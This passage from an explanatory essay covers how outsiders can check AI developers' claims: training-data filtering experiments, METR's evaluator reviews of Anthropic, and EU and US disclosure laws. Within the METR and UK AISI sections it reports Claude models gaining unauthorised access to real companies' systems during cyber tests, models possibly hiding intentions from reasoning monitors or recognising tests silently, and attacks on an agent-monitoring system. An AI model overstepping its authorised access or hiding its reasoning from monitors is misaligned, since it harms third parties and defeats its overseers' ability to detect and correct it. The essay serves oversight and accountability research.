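In 2025 Shayne Longpre, the proposal's lead author, and other colleagues followed it with a plan for what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw. They recommended a standard form for reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a flaw in one company's model may well exist in another's.

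These protections would make it safer to test a product, but they wouldn't help researchers find out why it behaves as it does, which requires control over how a model is made.

### Training a model with and without dangerous text

Developers often say they remove dangerous material from their training data. A customer can't tell whether this makes a closed model safer, because nobody sells the same model trained on unfiltered data. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford made their own comparison in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) by training several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

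Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. A gentler version ran the flagged documents from the final part through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless, removing only about 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training.

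The team measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Random guessing would score 25%, and the team trained its ordinary model just long enough to score about 50%. The filtered models scored much lower than the ordinary model on these questions but did as well on unrelated tests.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as someone who downloads an open model could. They trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the main training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

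Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a web search. None of the safeguards in the study withstood retraining combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

The models had the same design and amount of training, so the missing text is by far the most likely cause of the difference between them. Readers can check this themselves because the team released the models, data and code.

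### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its unreleased twin

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI made a similar claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about 400 times larger. It said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to release the weights and didn't want to advance what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own hacking test, while the released version solved 81%.

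*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot got these figures. The company had noticed that its model became better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. In the test, the model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, and it passes a task if it succeeds within three attempts.

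Maier calls this a rare with-and-without comparison, and Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a number that makes its safeguard look modest. But the scores suggest that the test was very small. All four scores that Constantin reports are whole numbers of tasks out of 21:

| Model | Score | Tasks out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
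| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |

If the test has 200 tasks or fewer, the number of tasks must be a multiple of 21 to produce all four percentages. With 21 tasks, the model succeeded on two fewer after the material was removed, which could easily be luck. With 42, the drop would be four tasks, which could also be luck. The rise from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro is much too large to be luck.

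Outsiders can check part of the claim, because anyone can now download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, though few have the hardware to run 2.8 trillion parameters. They can't repeat Moonshot's in-house test, but they can run a different one on the old and new models. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes have already tested Kimi K3. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Running K3.1 Pro on the same network would show how much more capable it is than K3.

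Outsiders could also train the released model on security material and see how quickly it gets better at hacking. If it soon overtook the 90.5% version, the removal would offer little protection against anyone with the money to do the same.

Testing the released model can't show what the removal achieved, because only Moonshot has the 90.5% version. Outsiders also can't check whether the two versions had the same amount of other training, whether Moonshot tested them in the same way, or whether the removal left ordinary programming unharmed. Moonshot has a good reason to keep the more dangerous version to itself, but it could publish which tasks each version solved or let an outside evaluator test both.

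### From small open models to large closed ones

A developer of a closed model might say that it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, and cite O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that this works. By the usual rule of thumb, each model in that paper took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, roughly a thousandth of the leaked estimate for GPT-4. Whether the result carries over to a much larger model is open to dispute.

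The result may carry over to models of other sizes, because a model of any size has trouble recalling a fact it has never read, and the experiment shows that the missing text caused the difference. Some properties of language models also change smoothly with size, which is why Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model was so accurate.

However, a larger model may be able to infer the removed material from what the filter left in. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites research in which a model's internal state and performance changed abruptly after it had merely trained on more data of the same kind. A safeguard that works at one model size could therefore stop working at another without warning.

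Kimi K3.1 Pro remained very good at hacking after Moonshot removed the security material, but this supports the sceptics less than it first seems to. The model differs from O'Brien and colleagues' models in more than size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the removal came too late to affect what K3 had already learned. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas the details of a particular virus are harder to reconstruct from general knowledge.

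The evidence against carry-over is more direct for methods that aim to shape a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. Training on documents about well-behaved AI, for example, worked for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. O'Brien and colleagues also trained on specially written documents, for a different purpose, but reported that they couldn't get it to work well at scale. If such methods don't transfer reliably between research teams, a success on a small open model is weak evidence about a large closed one.

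*Deep Ignorance* makes it reasonable to believe that filtering can keep specific facts out of a large model. Its results don't show how well a particular company's filter worked, and they are weak evidence about whether filtering would remove a skill or change how a model behaves. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would make it more informative. If filtering worked as well at 30 billion parameters as at one billion, it would be more likely to work at a trillion. If the effect shrank at each step, the developer of a large model could no longer cite the small-model results as support.

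## Evaluators with inside access and the evidence they may publish

Only Moonshot has the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material left in, and only OpenAI had GPT-4 without its safety training. A developer that won't publish such things can still show them to a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement and let the outsiders publish their conclusions. OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned a similar arrangement with unnamed third parties. Anthropic has since done this several times with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and reviews companies' claims about risk.

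### What deeper access adds

In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors miss too much if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. An auditor can get deeper access to the model, the developer's records, or both.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
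| Black-box | The model's answers to prompts | Count correct, harmful and refused answers |
| White-box | The parameters and internal calculations | Attack the model more effectively, retrain it, study its internal workings |
| Documentary | Training data, code, internal test results, interviews with staff | Find out how the developer made the model and what it already knows about it |

White-box access makes attacks more effective because the attacker doesn't have to guess at wordings. A program with access to the model's parameters can calculate how a small change to each part of a prompt would change the probability of a forbidden answer, then try the most promising changes. An evaluator can also alter the model's internal signals, as Anthropic did when it suppressed signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing a test.

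Evaluators with documentary access, which Casper and colleagues called "outside-the-box", can learn things they couldn't learn by testing the finished model, such as whether the developer trained it on situations resembling a safety test. Documentary access may also be the only way for outsiders to assess models the public can't use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers unreleased models as well as released ones.

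An evaluator may also get access to systems around the model that customers can't test. According to METR's list of its work, a staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The October 2025 pilot

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. METR spent about two months reading drafts and asking questions, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

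Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique of it by another Anthropic team, and sample data from its tests. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. Monitors read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a model penalised for revealing its intentions may learn to hide them.

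Anthropic first said that training had involved a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the pilot's best example of what documentary access can do, because the evidence was in the training records and Anthropic found it only after METR asked.

METR had fewer ways to catch a false answer. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist responses, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account didn't substantially conflict with the responses. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more compute, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. After the pilot, METR said its practices would not be robust to a developer trying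 to game the review.

Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred in the public report and asked METR to judge whether the redactions were reasonable. METR thought they were, and said that, of the redacted material, only the compute estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 mattered to its assessment. Readers therefore knew where material was missing and how much it mattered, but had to trust METR's account of what it showed. METR was also not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

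Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. METR's first draft listed six significant problems with Anthropic's report and 17 minor ones. The published review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. One of the three significant problems was that Opus 4 might recognise tests without mentioning it in its reasoning, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring.

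### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

METR's next reviews were more critical. In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low. But METR had seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. METR's confidence also rested partly on publicly observable evidence, since it said it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

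In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

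METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a field. This is more useful than simple agreement, because outsiders learn that the conclusion is probably right, that Anthropic's report doesn't establish it, and which other evidence supports it.

Anthropic's report had also relied heavily on unpublished internal tests and monitoring. Unlike the pilot, it had no marked redactions for METR to comment on. A company can avoid a debate over redactions by never putting the evidence in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out its internal evidence.

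In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's case, using only the internal version of the company's August report. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

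Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did, so someone who read only the public report would have got too favourable an impression. In the pilot, by contrast, METR had found that the hidden material supported Anthropic's case.

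An evaluator also can't review what the company hasn't noticed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff later found more transcripts while gathering material for METR, and that these contained a fourth incident. Preparing for an outside review had exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR read any of the new material. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so neither Anthropic nor METR could have taken it into account in March. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

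### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could and would deliberately cause harm. METR chose the questions itself rather than reviewing a case the companies had written. It tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and read non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. It then gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control over the rest of the published report.

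The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but were not asked to approve it. METR used a "qualified" redaction statement to warn readers when a company had removed something relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that deciding what was relevant was a subjective judgment, and some supporting details were removed without a warning.

METR also offered companies a "silent exit", a way to withdraw without a public announcement. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies influenced this option. It probably made companies easier to recruit, but it weakens any comparison between participating and missing companies, because readers can't tell whether a missing company refused to join or left after seeing its results.

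### The November 2026 assessment

METR's most extensive published review concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

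METR's access was almost entirely to documents. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

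METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with this conclusion.

| Finding | METR's estimate | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace of improvement | About 2 times the earlier pace; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Only in part, because the estimate also draws on redacted evidence |
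| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | The calculation, but not the scores of unreleased models |
| Benchmark index, all developers' models | 1.4 times | The same |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | About 80% | Very little, because METR's main reasons are redacted |

Anthropic's benchmark index, its version of one that Epoch AI designed, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of new models rose before and after October 2025. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one would be 1.9. But if the earlier period had been unusually slow for Anthropic, and 14 points a year was closer to normal, the ratio would be about 1.4.

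METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores indicated, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models belong in the calculation. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

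Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace, but that the internal models on METR's chart rule this out. Outsiders can read the points off that chart and refit the trend, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with DeepMind's chart, but they can't test the unreleased models to check whether the points are right.

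METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Someone without access to the private data can still check whether the public numbers fit together. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which seems hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true. Suppose researchers' work and the computing available for experiments matter equally, so that

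rate of discovery = √(research work × computing for experiments)

If compute for experiments follows its earlier trend, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times as much research work, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the rate of discovery would have to rise two- to threefold for overall progress to double, because progress also depends on the growth of training compute, which hasn't sped up. She raises the estimate for research work to about ten times as much because new ideas get harder to find.

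That is close to the staff's figure of 12, but it isn't strong confirmation, because Cotra chose the formula for its simplicity and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation shows that a large gain in individual productivity can be consistent with a much smaller gain in overall progress, but it can't establish the size of either gain.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the November assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its own conclusions depended on that evidence. It included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and details of its forecasts and what might slow progress.

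The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others. Readers can dispute the 1.9 figure by questioning METR's choice of models or assumptions, but they have little they can use to dispute the 80%. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful team might have read it differently. Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted version, so she also had to take the 80% on trust.

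METR disclosed its possible biases. During this period of contact with Anthropic, one team member discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

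In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That wording was true, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research anywhere near that precisely. By leaving out its uncertainty, Anthropic gave the impression that it was clearly below its threshold, when it might already have crossed it.

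METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the November assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

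Exposing this discrepancy required someone who could compare the two versions and was free to describe the difference. Outsiders could not have found it by testing Claude or reading the public report more carefully. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing the comparison and its disclosure, although the public had to wait three months.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Before the November assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to test and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. She therefore argues that evaluators should investigate open questions, as scientists do. In her view, readers should be able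 to judge difficult scientific questions for themselves, even if they have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying.

Cotra thinks publishing the evidence would let companies learn safety methods from one another in enough detail to try them. It would let scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, take part in setting standards. It would also let people judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator without anyone being able to tell.

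Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company withholds some information because it could help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive, including information about compute and training. The update presents access for evaluators as the alternative to publication. Anthropic said that the redactions for the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

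These reasons conflict with the first of Cotra's benefits, because she wants competitors to learn from the evidence and Anthropic redacts it so that they won't. Both could be right about different material. Learning how Anthropic monitors its agents may make a competitor safer, but learning which training methods work best will mostly speed up its AI development. Anyone who worries about the pace of that development, as Cotra and Anthropic's leaders both do, has a reason besides profit to keep training methods secret.

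That defence is stronger for instructions, such as how to carry out a training method, than for measurements. Rivals who read that Anthropic's methods had improved 2.5 times as fast this year as last would learn that faster progress was possible, but not how to achieve it, and METR had already announced the doubling. Outsiders can't tell which kind of material Anthropic removed, because some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, whereas it had called the redactions in the 2025 pilot reasonable.

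Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. For example, METR explained its methods in a report on another incident but didn't share its prompts or code. The November assessment falls much further short of her standard than that report does. She still called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, partly because of the finding that AI is now causing most of the speed-up. She accepted that finding because she trusted her colleagues. She may well be right to trust them, but a reader who doesn't know them can't reach the same conclusion in the same way.

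### Whether METR can stand in for everyone else

Readers who accept METR's word that Anthropic has doubled its pace are still judging the claim by its source, which Merton's norm of universalism rules out. Trusting a nonprofit that doesn't sell the models is an improvement over trusting the company that does, but readers still can't check the claim themselves.

The improvement depends on METR's independence. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, though it still needs the company's permission.

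Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it reviews, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges says an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

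The point about authority is hard to answer, as the abandoned check on computing illustrates. The charge that evaluators are too close to the companies fits the record less well. METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, said that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker in private than in public, and shown that its wording about the factor of two was misleading. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff also had not expected much acceleration before they found it. Still, nobody can compare these reviews with what a less friendly evaluator would have written from the same evidence.

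Other scientists can't easily repeat METR's work, and sometimes METR's own staff can't either. METR (2026) says it shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames. This guards against leaks, but it also means few colleagues can check the work for mistakes.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access. In October 2026, after signing a White House accord on outside evaluation, it announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has six members, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The lack of a veto removes the most troubling term of the October review. But a company can still redact the evidence for a conclusion,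 leaving the conclusion unsupported, as the November assessment shows.

Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If two evaluators studied the same private evidence separately and agreed, readers would have to rely less on either one's judgment. Readers would have more reason to believe the result if Anthropic hadn't chosen both evaluators. Evaluators of open-weight models don't need the developer to choose them. METR has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, and any other team with enough computing power could do the same.

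### A government tester and a scale for audits

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't depend on donors or the companies for its income. It also runs its own tests, so it has evidence that doesn't come from the developer's files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test from that summer in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

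The institute published its own report of the incident on 4 August. In October it published another investigation at the same time as Anthropic's, so readers had two accounts of the same events from organisations with different interests. This is better than a single account or a review that relies entirely on documents the company supplied. But the institute needed Anthropic to provide the model without its safeguards, and ordinary researchers can't repeat the test.

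Readers could also weigh such reviews more easily if they knew how thorough each one was. In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed four "AI assurance levels" for this purpose. They range from time-limited audits, in which the auditor takes much on trust, to continuous checking designed to catch a company trying to deceive its auditors.

None of METR's reviews of Anthropic is near the top of that scale. The pilot relied on Anthropic's answers and one interview, and the November team had eleven weeks and no access to the unreleased models. The embedded team could go further if it stays long enough and can examine records that Anthropic didn't select. If the level of each audit were published, readers could tell a brief review of one document from months of investigation. But they still wouldn't see the evidence, so even after an audit at the highest level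 they would have to take a figure like METR's 80% on the auditor's word.

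## Disclosure to regulators and disclosure to the public

METR could read Anthropic's files only because Anthropic gave it permission. A law can give officials similar access without the developer's permission. By December 2026, both the European Union and California require developers of the largest models to disclose information about them. Under these laws, officials receive most of the detail and the public receives a summary.

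### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they built it. Developers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, while those whose models were already on sale have until August 2027.

AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* lists four basic duties: technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The technical documentation covers nearly everything OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. An annex to the Act requires it to include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training method, the origin and selection of the data, the compute, the training time and the energy used. The developer has to keep this documentation ready, but hands it over only at the request of a national authority or the AI Office, the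 part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Developers of free, open-weight models don't have to write this documentation unless the model is among the most powerful, but they must still publish the data summary.

In July 2025 a group of independent experts finished a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives companies a standard way to comply. It includes a documentation form that lists who should receive each item. For example, the AI Office gets the parameter count to at least two significant figures, while a firm building on the model gets a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

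The public summary follows a template from the Commission. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes for the size of the data: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. It also names the large public datasets it used and lists the top 10% of websites by the amount of text it collected from them. A newspaper could find its site on that list. Someone worried about contamination could learn that the developer had collected text from a site that hosts test questions, but not whether it had removed those questions. Readers learn very little from the size boxes. If the GPT-4 leak was right about 13 trillion tokens, OpenAI would tick the same box as a developer that had used 50 trillion.

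A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has further duties, because the Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, although it can argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

Under the code, developers of these models send the AI Office a report on each one, with the tests they ran, the results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

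For the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone for ignoring these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The power to evaluate a model is the most useful for checking a developer's claims.

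The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, took effect in July. It postponed the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review notes that the duties of general-purpose model developers stayed on their original timetable.

By the end of 2025, the code had made little difference to what the public could read. Wan and colleagues scored companies on a transparency index and found that signatories did only slightly better than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The scoring took place before enforcement began, so the results don't measure the effect of the new powers.

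### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of third-party evaluators. The law doesn't require them to disclose the model's architecture, compute or training data.

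A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The description should let readers know where something is missing, as Anthropic's marked redactions did in METR's 2025 pilot. But the company decides what to redact and can also leave evidence out of the document entirely.

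California also receives information that the public doesn't. About every three months, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The state exempts these reports from public-records requests and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

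SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor could use this rule against a company that invented a test result. The rule would be harder to apply to a statement like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which was true but left out how uncertain the company was.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows.

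New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original defined large developers by compute, and that the amendments instead used California's revenue threshold. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

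New York kept the power to write further rules, which could matter more than the fines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will hold this power. The office could then ask for information that the legislature didn't list.

Both states' laws could still be overturned. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

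### xAI's challenge to the training data law

A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data, and all the disclosure it requires is public. Since January 2026, anyone who offers generative AI to Californians has had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of items, and whether the data contains copyrighted work or personal information.

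xAI sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. Its constitutional claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which among other things limit the government's power to compel speech, take private property without paying for it and enforce vague laws.

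PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In a background page on the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP expected a ruling by the end of the year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

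The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* announced a brief supporting California's law. The institute argues that governments should have wide freedom to require accurate, useful information about commercial products, and that the companies building AI shouldn't decide what the public learns about it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) also supports California, on behalf of 28 scholars and civil society groups.

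xAI's trade-secret argument is strongest if the law demands specific answers and weakest if it accepts vague ones. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a company used public web pages, licensed books and synthetic text. It could gain a lot from the names of the suppliers and the amount bought from each. The phrase "high-level summary" seems to allow the vague kind of answer, which makes the law easier to defend in court and less useful to anyone who wants to check a model's results.

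### The same model under both laws

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, releases it in California and the EU, and has signed the EU's code. The table lists what the laws in force in December 2026 require the developer to disclose.

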